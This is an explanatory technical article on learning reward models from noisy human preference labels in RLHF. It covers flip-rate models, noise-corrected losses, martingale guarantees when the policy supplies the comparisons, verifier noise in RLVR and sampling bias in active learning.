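# Learning from noisy preference labels when the policy being trained supplies the comparisons

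## What changes when the policy being trained supplies the comparisons people label?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems towards goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. People compare two of a system's outputs and label the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these labels to score any output, and the system then trains to produce outputs that score highly. Developers have applied the method to simulated robots, game-playing programs and, most visibly, the language models behind chatbots. Annotators get tired, misread things and click the wrong button, so some of the labels are wrong.

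Much of the settled theory on learning from wrong labels builds on 1988 work by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird. The classical part of that theory covers data from a single, unchanging source. In RLHF, the source is often the policy being trained, which changes as it learns, so a wrong label can affect which outputs people compare later.

### Once around the loop

The policy is the system being trained, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. A comparison is a pair of outputs shown side by side to an annotator. In round t of training a language model, the current policy generates two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks one. The training loop adds the pair and the annotator's choice to the dataset, refits the reward model to the whole dataset, and updates the policy to score higher under the refitted reward model. Round t + 1 then starts with a policy that generates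 somewhat different answers.

The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the loop one comparison at a time, which suits proofs, but companies work in batches. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), developers of the period typically repeated the loop once a week, giving each new model to crowdworkers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier version that ran all parts of the loop simultaneously, on simulated robots and Atari games. Annotators compared video clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

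*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) contrasts offline and online learning, which differ in where the comparisons come from. Offline, the learner fits a reward model to a fixed log of comparisons, which the model has no influence on. Online, the policy that generates the comparison in round t depends on the t − 1 earlier labels, including the wrong ones. The earlier comparisons and their labels are called the history.

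Developers accept this entanglement because, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) points out, a reward model fitted to the original model's outputs will face a large shift when it has to score those of a very different model. The researchers therefore kept collecting labels and refitted the reward model 19 times during a run. This mattered for summarising text but not for simpler changes of style. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a cleaner test by Anthropic's researchers, who trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from early models and another on a dataset of the same size that included outputs of later, improved policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Still, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the need for such fresh data "not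 well documented", and adds that in practice "on-policy" often means only that the outputs come from the current family of models.

To turn picks into scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the true rewards of two outputs, then

P(annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. At a gap of 0 the choice is a coin toss; at 0.5 the better output wins about 62% of the time, at 2 about 88%, and at 4 about 98%. Training looks for scores that minimise the cross-entropy loss,

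loss = − Σ log P(recorded winner beats recorded loser)

where P now uses the reward model's own scores and the sum runs over all comparisons so far. A label to which the model gave 88% adds 0.13 to the loss. The opposite label adds 2.13. Labels that surprise the model therefore pull hardest on it, which is why mistakes do damage and also why some methods filter out labels whose loss is too high.

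### Honest wavering and plain mistakes

Under the Bradley-Terry model, some labels favor the worse output even when no annotator is tired or misclicks. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how often this happens in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They replaced annotators with a gold reward model, a large reward model that stands in for human judgment, and drew labels for 300,000 pairs of answers at the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Of these labels, 33.6% favored the answer with the lower gold score.

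A mistake is an extra event on top of this. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, model labelling in two stages. The annotator first forms a preference, at the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Then something external, such as a distraction or somebody tampering with the data, may reverse the record. The flip rate e is the probability of that reversal. If p is the probability that the annotator prefers A, the record shows A with probability

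(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p)

*Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, contrasts a simulated teacher who follows Bradley-Terry with a mistaken teacher. The first errs mostly on close comparisons, while the second corrupts easy and hard ones alike and so produces labels "that no reward function can explain". Christiano and colleagues had earlier assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because human error does not fall to zero as the difference in reward between the two options grows. Since a random answer agrees with the real preference half the time, this amounts to a flip rate of 5%.

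The two are hard to separate in real data. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the difference is in the direction Bradley-Terry predicts. We cannot tell from the retest how many reversals were slips, honest wavering, or changes of mind.

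A comparison may look close because the outputs are nearly equal in value or because the difference between them is hard to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, argues that standard reward modelling conflates the two. In votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots, Xing found a cyclic pattern (A over B, B over C, C over A) larger than sampling noise, which no single score per output can represent. The two-stage model is therefore a simplification, but it is worth keeping because it makes the problem with the loop easy to compute.

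### The same annotators, worse labels

Suppose a policy's early comparisons have a reward gap of 2, its late comparisons have a gap of 0.5, and the annotators' flip rate is 0.2 throughout.

Early in training, an annotator prefers the better output with probability 0.88. The recorded label favors the worse output if the annotator preferred it and the label was not flipped (0.8 × 0.12), or if the annotator preferred the better output and the label was flipped (0.2 × 0.88). Together these come to about 27%. Late in training, the probability of preferring the better output is 0.62, and the same sum gives about 43%, even though the annotators have not changed.

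The make-up of the bad labels changes as well. Flips account for about 65% of early labels that contradict the better output, but only about 29% of late ones. The rest of the late ones are honest votes for an output that was nearly as good. Without flips, 12% of early labels and 38% of late labels would have contradicted the better output. The same flip rate raises those shares by 15 percentage points early and only 5 late, because reversing a label does little harm when the choice was already close to a coin toss.

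The gap between a policy's two outputs is likely to shrink during training, because both outputs tend to be good as the policy improves, and RLHF also tends to narrow the range of things a policy produces. The Anthropic researchers found that their reward model agreed with annotators on 74% of test comparisons from early models, 70% of those from a stage that kept the best of several sampled answers, and 67% of those from online RLHF policies. They took the decline to mean that better answers are harder to tell apart. They are probably right, but agreement was measured against the annotators' labels, so more careless labelling in the later batches would have produced the same decline.

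The rise from 27% to 43% depends on labelers honestly wavering when two clips are close, which many robotics experiments leave out. For example, *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated teacher who always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, then flips the teacher's labels at a fixed rate. With a flip rate of 0.2, 20% of the labels would favor the worse clip, however large or small the gap in reward. Such an experiment can show how a method copes with mistakes while the policy changes, but it cannot show labels getting worse because the comparisons got closer.

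### Three changes that can look alike

The running example contains a policy shift, which is a change in the comparisons annotators see, caused by a change in the policy. The rule that produces a label for any given comparison stays the same, so this is what statisticians call covariate shift. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how covariate shift can do harm even with perfect annotators. If the reward model is too simple to match human judgment everywhere, the version that best fits the old outputs generally differs from the version that best fits the new ones, and unlimited labels on the old outputs will not remove the difference.

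Preference drift is a change in what annotators would truly prefer for the same comparison. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, model it by adding time to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the reward r(x, a, t) depends on the prompt x, the answer a and the date t. New information or a change in who does the labelling can cause drift. They observe that the change looks like label noise to a method that ignores the date.

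The flip rate can also change while the comparisons and the preferences stay the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tracked individual annotators in CIFAR-10H, where each person labelled 200 images in a row. One annotator was nearly perfect for about the first 120 images and then got much worse. Another improved at the start, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session and slipped in the second half. Those images had correct answers to check against, which preference data lacks. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that raters' judgments of chatbot answers shift in the same way within a session, and proposes an audit to test for it.

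Any of these changes, alone, could have produced the late figure in the running example. The table applies the two-stage formula to each.

| Change since the early rounds | Reward gap | Flip rate | Comparisons whose true order has reversed | Labels against the originally better output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.2 | 0% | 27% |
| Policy shift | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0% | 43% |
| Rise in flip rate | 2 | 0.404 | 0% | 43% |
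| Preference drift | 2 | 0.2 | 34% | 43% |

Each row calls for a different response. After a policy shift, the annotators are as accurate as before, and the reward model should be trained on more of their labels for the new comparisons. A higher flip rate calls for better annotators or a loss that corrects for their mistakes. Under preference drift, the old labels are out of date, and the new ones should get more weight.

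The problem is worse in practice than the table suggests, because nobody can observe the last column without knowing which output is truly better. The people running the loop see only how often the labels disagree with the reward model, and that disagreement also grows when the reward model is wrong about a kind of output that was rare in its training data.

### What the classical guarantees assume

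A robustness guarantee is a theorem about a learner that is trained on noisy labels and tested on clean ones. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the standard form. For a chosen error tolerance ε and failure probability δ, a learner given enough noisy examples must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a rule whose error on clean data is below ε. The kind of noise determines whether any number of examples is enough and, if so, how many are needed.

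With a constant flip rate, every label flips with the same probability e, somewhere below one half. A short calculation then links the error a learner can measure to the error it cares about:

error on noisy labels = e + (1 − 2e) × error on clean labels

At e = 0.2, a rule that is wrong on 10% of comparisons disagrees with 26% of the noisy labels, and a rule that is wrong on 30% disagrees with 38%. The more accurate rule still fits the noisy labels better, so choosing the rule with the best fit works but takes more data. The sample-size bound that Diochnos presents grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², which is about 2.8 here.

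Under pair-dependent noise, the flip rate varies with the comparison, and noisy labels can rank a worse rule above a better one. For example, one rule might err on 10% of comparisons, all with flawless labels, and another on 15%, all with a flip rate of 0.4. Noisy labels penalise each error in proportion to 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate, so the first rule's penalty is 10 points and the second's is only 3. A perfect rule would still beat both, if the learner's class contains one. Bounded noise, or Massart noise, is pair-dependent noise whose flip rate never exceeds some fixed value below one half. Tsybakov noise lets the rate approach one half, provided that such comparisons are rare. In the adversarial case, a coin toss decides when an opponent may tamper with a label, and the opponent then chooses whether to flip it, knowing everything that has happened so far.

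The running example fits these categories less neatly than its constant flip rate suggests. If the aim is to learn which output is truly better, labelers' honest wavering also counts as noise, and the noise rate depends on the pair. It is 27% at a gap of 2, 43% at a gap of 0.5, and close to 50% for near-ties. The rate has no upper bound below one half unless the gaps stay away from zero. Noise also does much more harm as the rate rises, with the factor 1/(1 − 2e)² growing from about 5 at the early rate of 27% to more than 45 at the late rate of 43%.

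Classical results for constant and bounded noise also assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. According to Diochnos, this match between training and test data is usually crucial for rigorous results. Even in the adversarial version, where one label may depend on earlier ones, the inputs are drawn from a fixed distribution without tampering. Theory for RLHF often starts from similar assumptions. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) first assumes that preference data are independent and identically distributed, which reasonably describes an offline log.

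The online loop violates both parts of that assumption. The first part is that the comparisons come from a single distribution. Suppose close comparisons of the kind common late in training make up 2% of the early data. A reward model guaranteed to have at most 2% error on the early data may still be wrong about every one of them. If the policy then changes until such comparisons are 80% of what it produces, the error can reach 80%. The theorem still holds, because it covers only the early distribution.

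Independence also fails, because the proofs rely on errors cancelling out as unrelated examples accumulate, and in the loop the examples are related. A wrong label in round 3 changes the reward model, which changes the policy and therefore the comparisons in every later round. Cheng and colleagues give the shifting data as one reason why robust training methods from ordinary deep learning are hard to carry over to this setting.

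Even though the comparison in round t depends on earlier rounds, the annotator's error on it can still be independently random given the history. Which guarantees can be proved from that randomness alone? When labels begin to disagree with the reward model more often, can we tell annotator mistakes from comparisons the reward model has not yet learned to judge?

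## Do noise-corrected losses stay valid when past answers shape the next question?

If labels flip at random and the learner knows the flip rate, changing the loss can cancel the average effect of the flips. Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues published this method for ordinary classification in 2013, and *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) adapted it to comparisons of a language model's answers. Both proofs assume a fixed source of data. But the step that removes the noise works on one label at a time, so it still applies when past answers shape the next question.

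### Cancelling the flips on average

Take a comparison of outputs A and B. Let loss(A) be the reward model's ordinary loss on the label "A is better", and loss(B) its loss on the opposite label. Training should use the loss on the annotator's real preference, but the learner sees only the record. So we look for two numbers, a to use when the record shows A and b to use when it shows B, that give the right loss on average whichever output the annotator really preferred:

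(1 − e) × a + e × b = loss(A)

e × a + (1 − e) × b = loss(B)

The upper line covers an annotator who prefers A. The record then shows A with probability 1 − e and B with probability e. Solving the two equations gives

a = ((1 − e) × loss(A) − e × loss(B)) / (1 − 2e)

and b is the same expression with A and B swapped. The corrected loss is therefore (1 − e) times the loss on the recorded label, minus e times the loss on the opposite label, all divided by 1 − 2e.

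We can check this by substituting a and b into the upper line. The loss(B) terms cancel, and loss(A) has the coefficient ((1 − e)² − e²) / (1 − 2e), which equals 1.

Suppose the reward model gives A an 88% chance of winning, so that the ordinary losses are 0.13 for A and 2.13 for B. At a flip rate of 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.54 and 2.79. If the annotator really preferred A, the corrected loss averages 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss for A.

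The negative number is not a slip. With the cross-entropy loss, the formula simplifies to

corrected loss = ordinary loss − e / (1 − 2e) × (score of recorded winner − score of recorded loser)

At e = 0.2, the correction subtracts a third of the difference in scores from the loss. The corrected loss has no lower limit, so a network flexible enough to fit every label separately can keep reducing it by widening the score difference in favor of each recorded preference, including the flipped ones. The corrected loss is right on average for any given reward model, but training still needs a cap on the scores, early stopping or something similar.

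### A fair game, whichever comparisons the policy supplies

In round t, the history settles which comparison the annotator sees, and only afterwards does chance decide whether the label flips. Fix some reward model, and call the corrected loss minus the clean loss the error for that round. If s is the model's score for the output the annotator really preferred, minus its score for the other one, the error is

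−e × s / (1 − 2e), with probability 1 − e (no flip)

(1 − e) × s / (1 − 2e), with probability e (flip)

These errors average to zero for every value of s. A wrong label in round 3 may well have changed which comparison appears in round 50, and therefore s, but the expected error in round 50 is still zero.

Such a running total is a martingale, meaning that its expected next change is zero given everything that has happened so far. For example, a gambler in a fair game can choose each stake after seeing all earlier results and still have no expected gain. In the training loop, the policy's comparisons correspond to the gambler's stakes, since both can depend on earlier results.

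Averages of martingale errors settle down much as averages of independent errors do. If no score difference exceeds S, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives

P(average error over T rounds is larger than u) ≤ 2 × exp(−2T × u² × (1 − 2e)² / S²)

where "larger" means in either direction. With S = 4, getting within 0.1 of the clean loss with 95% confidence takes about 8,200 comparisons at a flip rate of 0.2, and about 74,000 at 0.4. The number grows with 1/(1 − 2e)², as in the classical bound for a constant flip rate, and that factor reaches 25 at e = 0.4. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues found the same factor for a fixed dataset, where their corrected method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as the ordinary method needs with clean labels.

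The inequality applies to a reward model fixed in advance, but the loop uses the same labels to choose its reward model. The usual remedy is to make the bound hold for all candidate models at once. With a million candidates, this raises the number of comparisons needed from 8,200 to about 39,000. Neural networks have infinitely many possible parameter settings, so a proof for them needs a measure of complexity that works for dependent data. For large networks, such bounds are usually far too loose to be useful for deciding how many labels to buy.

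A more serious limit is that the guarantee covers only the average loss on comparisons the loop has already collected. The correction accounts for flipped labels in those comparisons but does not make them representative of the next policy's answers, which is what importance weights are for.

The argument also requires that the flip rate is known and that, given the comparison and the real preference, the chance of a flip doesn't depend on the history. The second condition fails if annotators tire and make more errors later in a session, or if the interface shows them the reward model's guess. If the flip rate varies in a known way, the learner can use the right rate for each comparison in the formula, and the argument still works.

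Discarding labels after they arrive can bias a noise-corrected loss, even though choosing comparisons beforehand is harmless. Suppose a filter removes half of the flipped labels and a tenth of the correct ones. A flip rate of 20% then falls to about 12% among the remaining labels, and a correction that still assumes 20% will overcorrect. The new rate also depends on which labels the reward model gave low probability, and therefore on the history.

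### What an uncorrected reward model learns

When labels flip at random at a constant rate below one half, the better output still wins more comparisons, but an uncorrected reward model underestimates the reward gap because it infers the gap from the recorded wins.

At a flip rate of 0.2, a true gap of 2 gives recorded wins of 72.8%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.99 in the Bradley-Terry model. A true gap of 0.5 appears as 0.30, and a gap of 4 as 1.32. No gap can appear larger than 1.39, because one record in five is flipped even when the annotator is certain. An earlier version of *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) includes the general result that flips shrink the log-odds, which here equal the gap. Very small gaps are multiplied by about 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate, or 0.6 in this case. Larger gaps shrink proportionally more.

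If every reward gap shrank by the same factor, developers could compensate by weakening the penalty they usually place on the policy for moving away from its starting point. Weakening the penalty cannot fix uneven shrinkage. A gap of 2 is four times as large as a gap of 0.5, but it now looks only 3.3 times as large, so the policy trades the two advantages off wrongly.

The distortion also depends on which comparisons the policy supplies. Take three outputs with true rewards of 4, 2 and 0. The recorded labels imply a gap of 0.99 between neighbors and 1.32 between the best and the worst, but two gaps of 0.99 add up to 1.97, so no set of scores fits all three pairs. If the data contain only comparisons of neighbors, the learned gap between neighbors is 0.99. If all three pairs are equally common, it is 0.79. The annotators, outputs and flip rate are the same in both cases, so a policy shift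 can change the learned rewards even for outputs whose own comparisons have not changed.

### Proofs and experiments with a fixed dataset

*Provably Robust DPO* applies the correction to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that skips the separate reward model and trains the policy straight on the comparisons. An output's score is, up to a constant factor, the logarithm of how much likelier it is under the trained policy than under the starting model. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known, constant flip rate and independent comparisons, all sampled from the starting model. For policies that are log-linear in d features, they show that the error in the learned parameters is at most of order

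1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n)

for n comparisons. To turn that into a bound on the policy's reward, they also need the starting model's outputs to vary along every feature. The theorem covers a policy that learns from somebody else's comparisons, not one that produces its own.

In their main experiment, a GPT-2 model completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards. They dropped pairs with nearly equal rewards, flipped 40% of the labels and trained on 10,000 comparisons. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO reached a mean reward of 0.88. The corrected version reached 0.99, as good as training on clean labels. They also applied the correction to a reward model and trained a policy against that model, which is closer to RLHF. The policy's mean reward was 0.78 without the correction, 0.94 with it and 0.99 with clean labels.

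Like the noise correction, label smoothing combines the losses on the recorded and the opposite label, with weights 1 − e and e, but it adds them where the correction subtracts. This makes the model more cautious, even though the flips have already weakened the labels. At e = 0.2, the flips reduced the gap of 2 to 0.99, and label smoothing would reduce it further to 0.56. In the film-review experiment, label smoothing did worse than plain DPO (0.83 against 0.88), although it helped the reward model, raising the policy's mean reward from 0.78 to 0.87.

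A learner that only has to identify the better output may not need a correction. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied ordinary losses, including DPO's, after a limited number of training steps. They draw examples independently from two clusters on a high-dimensional sphere, one for each preferred answer. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the share of clean comparisons that the model gets wrong stays close to zero until the flip rate e comes within a margin of one half, and that margin shrinks as the dataset grows. For looser or closer clusters, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2e)²), up to logarithmic factors, where γ measures how tight the clusters are. The corrected loss has the same 1/(1 − 2e)² factor, so omitting the correction does not avoid the need for more data as noise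 increases.

Im and Li then trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions about an AI's attitudes and flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels. Accuracy held up to higher flip rates on a topic where the model's internal representations of the two kinds of question were far apart than on one where they were close together. Im and Li name online learning as an open question, and there is some reason to expect trouble there. If a later policy's comparisons are harder to tell apart inside the model as well as for people, the number of labels needed will rise even at a constant flip rate. The bound also concerns only the order of the outputs, so a reward model that gets every order right can still pass on the shrunken gaps.

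### When the flip rate is a guess

In practice, nobody hands the learner a flip rate. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation. If the correction uses a rate e′ where the true rate is e, a reward model with enough data will fit the probability

1/2 + (1 − 2e) / (1 − 2e′) × (p − 1/2)

instead of p, the probability that the annotator really prefers the better output. The table shows what this does to the two gaps of the running example when the true flip rate is 0.2.

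| Flip rate used in the correction | Fitted gap, true gap 0.5 | Fitted gap, true gap 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 1.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 3.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.77 | no finite value |

Overestimating the noise rate distorts the score gap more than underestimating it, so a low estimate is safer when the rate is uncertain. An estimate five points too low shrinks a true gap of 2 to 1.56, while one five points too high inflates it to 3.10. With an estimate of 0.30, the formula gives a probability above 1 for every true gap above about 1.6, and training pushes the scores apart without limit.

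The learner can't determine the flip rate from labels on a single pair of outputs, however many people label it. A recorded win rate of 72.8% fits a reward gap of 2 with a flip rate of 0.2, but it fits a gap of 0.99 with no flips equally well. Three outputs with rewards of 4, 2 and 0 provide more information, because the gap between the best and worst must equal the sum of the two gaps between neighbors. If no labels had been flipped, the records for neighboring pairs would imply that the best output beats the worst 87.8% of the time. The recorded share is only 78.9%, which shows that some labels were flipped.

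This signal weakens as the policy improves. For three outputs spaced 0.5 apart, the corresponding figures are 64.4% and 63.9%. A few hundred labels are enough to detect a nine-point difference, but detecting a half-point difference takes tens of thousands. If the gaps fail to add up for another reason, such as the cyclic votes that Xing found in Chatbot Arena, the method still attributes the failure to flips.

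A developer who wants to estimate the noise rate will probably do it early, when comparisons are easy, or else pay for trusted labels on a sample. Either way, using the estimate for later policies assumes that annotators will keep making errors at the same rate. If the policy learns to write longer answers and annotators start to skim, the old estimate is too low, and the martingale argument fails because the average error is no longer zero.

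A symmetric loss does not require an estimate of the flip rate e. For such a loss, loss(A) + loss(B) always equals the same constant K. One example is one minus the probability the model gives to the recorded label. With flips, the average loss is (1 − 2e) × clean loss + e × K, so the model that minimises the noisy loss also minimises the clean loss for any e below one half. This again holds round by round. The protection is weaker when the flip rate depends on the pair, because the noisy loss can then rank a worse model above a better one. The loss also discards the strength of a preference, since it pushes the model towards 100% whether an annotator prefers A 62% or 98% of the time. This is fine for learning which answer is preferred, but RLHF also requires the size of the gap.

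### Learning a different flip rate for every pair

Xu and colleagues, whose two-stage model of labelling appeared above, let the flip rate depend on the comparison. Their method, FA-DPO, keeps the negative log loss but applies it to the probability of the recorded label after accounting for possible flips. A small logistic regression estimates the flip rate from the lengths of the two answers, their predictability under the model, and the difference in their scores. Training alternates between this regression and the policy.

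The two corrections change the weight of surprising labels in opposite directions. Suppose the flip rate is 0.2 and the model gave the recorded label a 12% chance. In ordinary DPO, the label has a weight of 0.88 in the model's update. The corrected loss of *Provably Robust DPO* raises this to 1.21, because it adds the same amount for every label and relies on flips in the other direction to cancel the errors on average. FA-DPO lowers it to 0.23, because a label the model gives a low probability is more likely to be a flip. This makes training steadier, but it also counts the model's own prediction as evidence against the annotator's label, which hinders learning if the comparison is of a new kind and the model is wrong.

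Both corrections can in principle remain valid in the loop, because the recorded label has the predicted probabilities whatever history produced the comparison. The corrected loss matches the clean loss for any reward model, even a poor one, but FA-DPO needs stronger assumptions. Its consistency theorem requires correct flip rates, and Xu and colleagues' proof that the regression converges to those rates requires an already accurate preference model, so each guarantee assumes the result of the other.

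They tested it on fixed datasets with simulated flips. With 40% of labels flipped in UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot answers, the small model Pythia-1B trained with it reached 70.8% accuracy on clean test comparisons. Ordinary DPO reached 51.9%, and the constant-rate correction reached 47.7%, slightly worse than guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 78.9%, 65.0% and 64.0%.

The simulation explains much of the difference. A flipping model scored each pair, and the researchers flipped every pair whose score exceeded a threshold. The flip rate was therefore 0 for some comparisons and 1 for others, about as far from constant as possible. The test favors FA-DPO because its regression used length, one of the features that determined the flips. But it still shows that knowing the average flip rate helps little when the flips are concentrated in particular comparisons. If the policy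 being trained supplied the comparisons, the regression would also have to keep working when the policy began producing answers longer than any the regression had been fitted to.

### Tests on the policy's own answers

The closest thing to a test of the correction inside the loop comes from mathematics and programming. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic verifier marks each of the policy's answers right or wrong, and verifiers make mistakes. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, adapted Natarajan's correction to this case:

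corrected reward = (verifier's mark − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

For every answer, the corrected reward averages to the true mark, 1 or 0, whichever policy wrote the answer. Without the correction, the gap in average reward between answers with true marks of 1 and 0 is multiplied by the denominator, which is 1 − 2e if both error rates equal e.

GRPO, a common training algorithm, cancels the noise correction. It samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. The correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and these steps undo both. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either used a variant that skips the division or replaced the divisor with an estimate of the noise-free standard deviation.

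They trained Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics problems with a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.3. Accuracy was 65.9% without the correction, 70.6% with it and 74.3% with clean rewards. In one setting, a Llama model scored 71.0% with corrected rewards and 65.7% with clean ones. The researchers suggest that the correction may act as a regulariser. Another possible explanation is that results vary a good deal from run to run, in which case the smaller gains deserve some caution.

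They then replaced the simulated errors with those of real reward models. One of them, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones, and correcting for these errors raised the Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. The error rates came from about 1,500 calibration examples, half of which were correct answers with altered numbers. The correction used these rates throughout training, although a policy's own mistakes may not resemble the altered answers. It still helped, perhaps because a wrong estimate does less harm here than in fitting a reward model. A wrong estimate changes the size of every update by the same factor but doesn't change the direction.

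Theorists disagree about how much uncorrected noise harms the final policy. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls the shrinkage factor J. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that this analysis predicts slower learning when J is positive, no learning when it is zero and collapse when it is negative. If J is positive and nothing ties the policy to its starting point, the policy should eventually reach the same accuracy as it would without noise. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model, noisy rewards lead to a worse final policy however long training lasts. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes a direct test on two small Qwen models, in which sampling many more answers per question did not close the gap in accuracy.

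Error rates may change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that had no answer key. As the models writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17%. Suppose it also rejected 10% of correct answers throughout. J would then fall from 0.58 to 0.07, and a correction calibrated at the start would deliver about an eighth of the intended signal at the end. These figures compare different models, not stages of one training run, and Gupta and Joshi call the same drift in verifiers with an answer key a hypothesis. Still, stronger models make subtler mistakes, and human annotators probably miss more of those too.

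One response is to keep measuring the noise rate during training. The survey describes a method by Cai and colleagues that updates the false-negative rate by sending about 10% of the answers rejected by a simple rule to a second, small verifier. The method raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the false negatives depended on the format of the answer, and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. An RLHF team could do something similar by sending a random share of each batch to a more careful annotator.

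Even knowing the true error rate does not help if the errors are not random. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a Qwen model on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong reference answers that the same model had produced earlier. They gave Cai's correction the exact noise rates, but neither it nor any of four other improved algorithms consistently beat plain GRPO, and all of them ended up 3 to 7 points below training on clean data. The correction also failed on real human errors in a dataset of database queries, where 62% of 600 sampled examples needed fixing.

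The reason is that the martingale argument needs errors that are random given the question and the answer. A wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time the policy makes it, so averaging can't remove the error. The model also already tended to make these mistakes. When all the reference answers were wrong, its average reward during training was 149% higher than on clean data. An annotator who consistently mistakes a certain kind of bad answer for a good one would have the same effect on a reward model, and more labels from that annotator would only make the reward model more confident in the error.

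RLVR also omits the reuse of old labels. The verifier marks fresh answers in every round and the policy learns directly from those marks, so no reward model trains on a growing history of labels from earlier policies. The experiments support the correction for answers that come from a changing policy, but in RLHF the corrected labels must also remain useful after the policy has changed.

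## What does active learning theory guarantee when the learner picks what gets labelled?

A policy can generate far more comparisons than annotators have time to judge. In active learning, the learner chooses which ones they label, often by requesting labels for the examples that are hardest for it to predict. The martingale argument still holds when the learner chooses, but it covers only the comparisons that annotators see, and the learner may skip those whose labels would have corrected its errors.

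### A learner that never asks the right question

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* illustrates the problem with points on a line, in four groups that hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data from left to right. The first group is negative and the second is positive. The third is negative in its left half and positive in its right half, and the fourth is positive. All of these labels are correct. The learner can only choose a threshold and call everything to the right of it positive.

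The best threshold lies between the first two groups and misclassifies 2.5% of the data, the negative half of the third group. Suppose the learner starts with ten random labels and repeatedly queries the point closest to its current threshold. There is a 35% chance that all ten labels come from the two large groups. In that case, the threshold starts near the middle of the line, in the third group, and every later query is also in that group. The learner ends up with a threshold in the middle of the third group and an error of 5%. More labels don't reduce this error, because the learner confidently predicts that the points in the second group are negative and never queries them.

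This is sampling bias, where the labelled examples no longer resemble the data on which the learner has to be accurate. Labelling only the comparisons that a reward model scores as close carries the same risk. If the model is confidently wrong about some kind of answer, annotators will never see the comparisons that would reveal the mistake.

### Tossing a coin before asking

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, remove the bias by leaving part of the choice to chance. For each new example, the learner sets a probability p, which may depend on the example and on the whole history, and requests a label with that probability. If the label arrives, its loss counts 1/p times. If the learner doesn't ask, the example adds nothing. The expected contribution is

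p × (1/p) × loss + (1 − p) × 0 = loss

whatever the value of p. The learner tosses the coin before it sees the label, so the calculation holds for any pattern of label noise, including noise concentrated on particular examples. Like the noise correction, it would fail if a filter discarded labels after they arrived. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) still relies on the same division by p.

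In Dasgupta's example, suppose the learner never lets p, its probability of requesting a point's label, fall below 0.1. Of 1,000 points, about 50 belong to the neglected second group. The learner will request labels for roughly five of them and count each one ten times, so the group gets its full weight and the learner chooses the better threshold.

The proof that the estimate converges is again a martingale argument, and it requires p to stay above some floor. A low floor saves labels but makes the estimate more variable. Beygelzimer and colleagues' worst-case bound allows for up to 2/p² times as many labels as ordinary learning would need, where p is set to its floor. For a floor of 0.1, that is 200 times as many.

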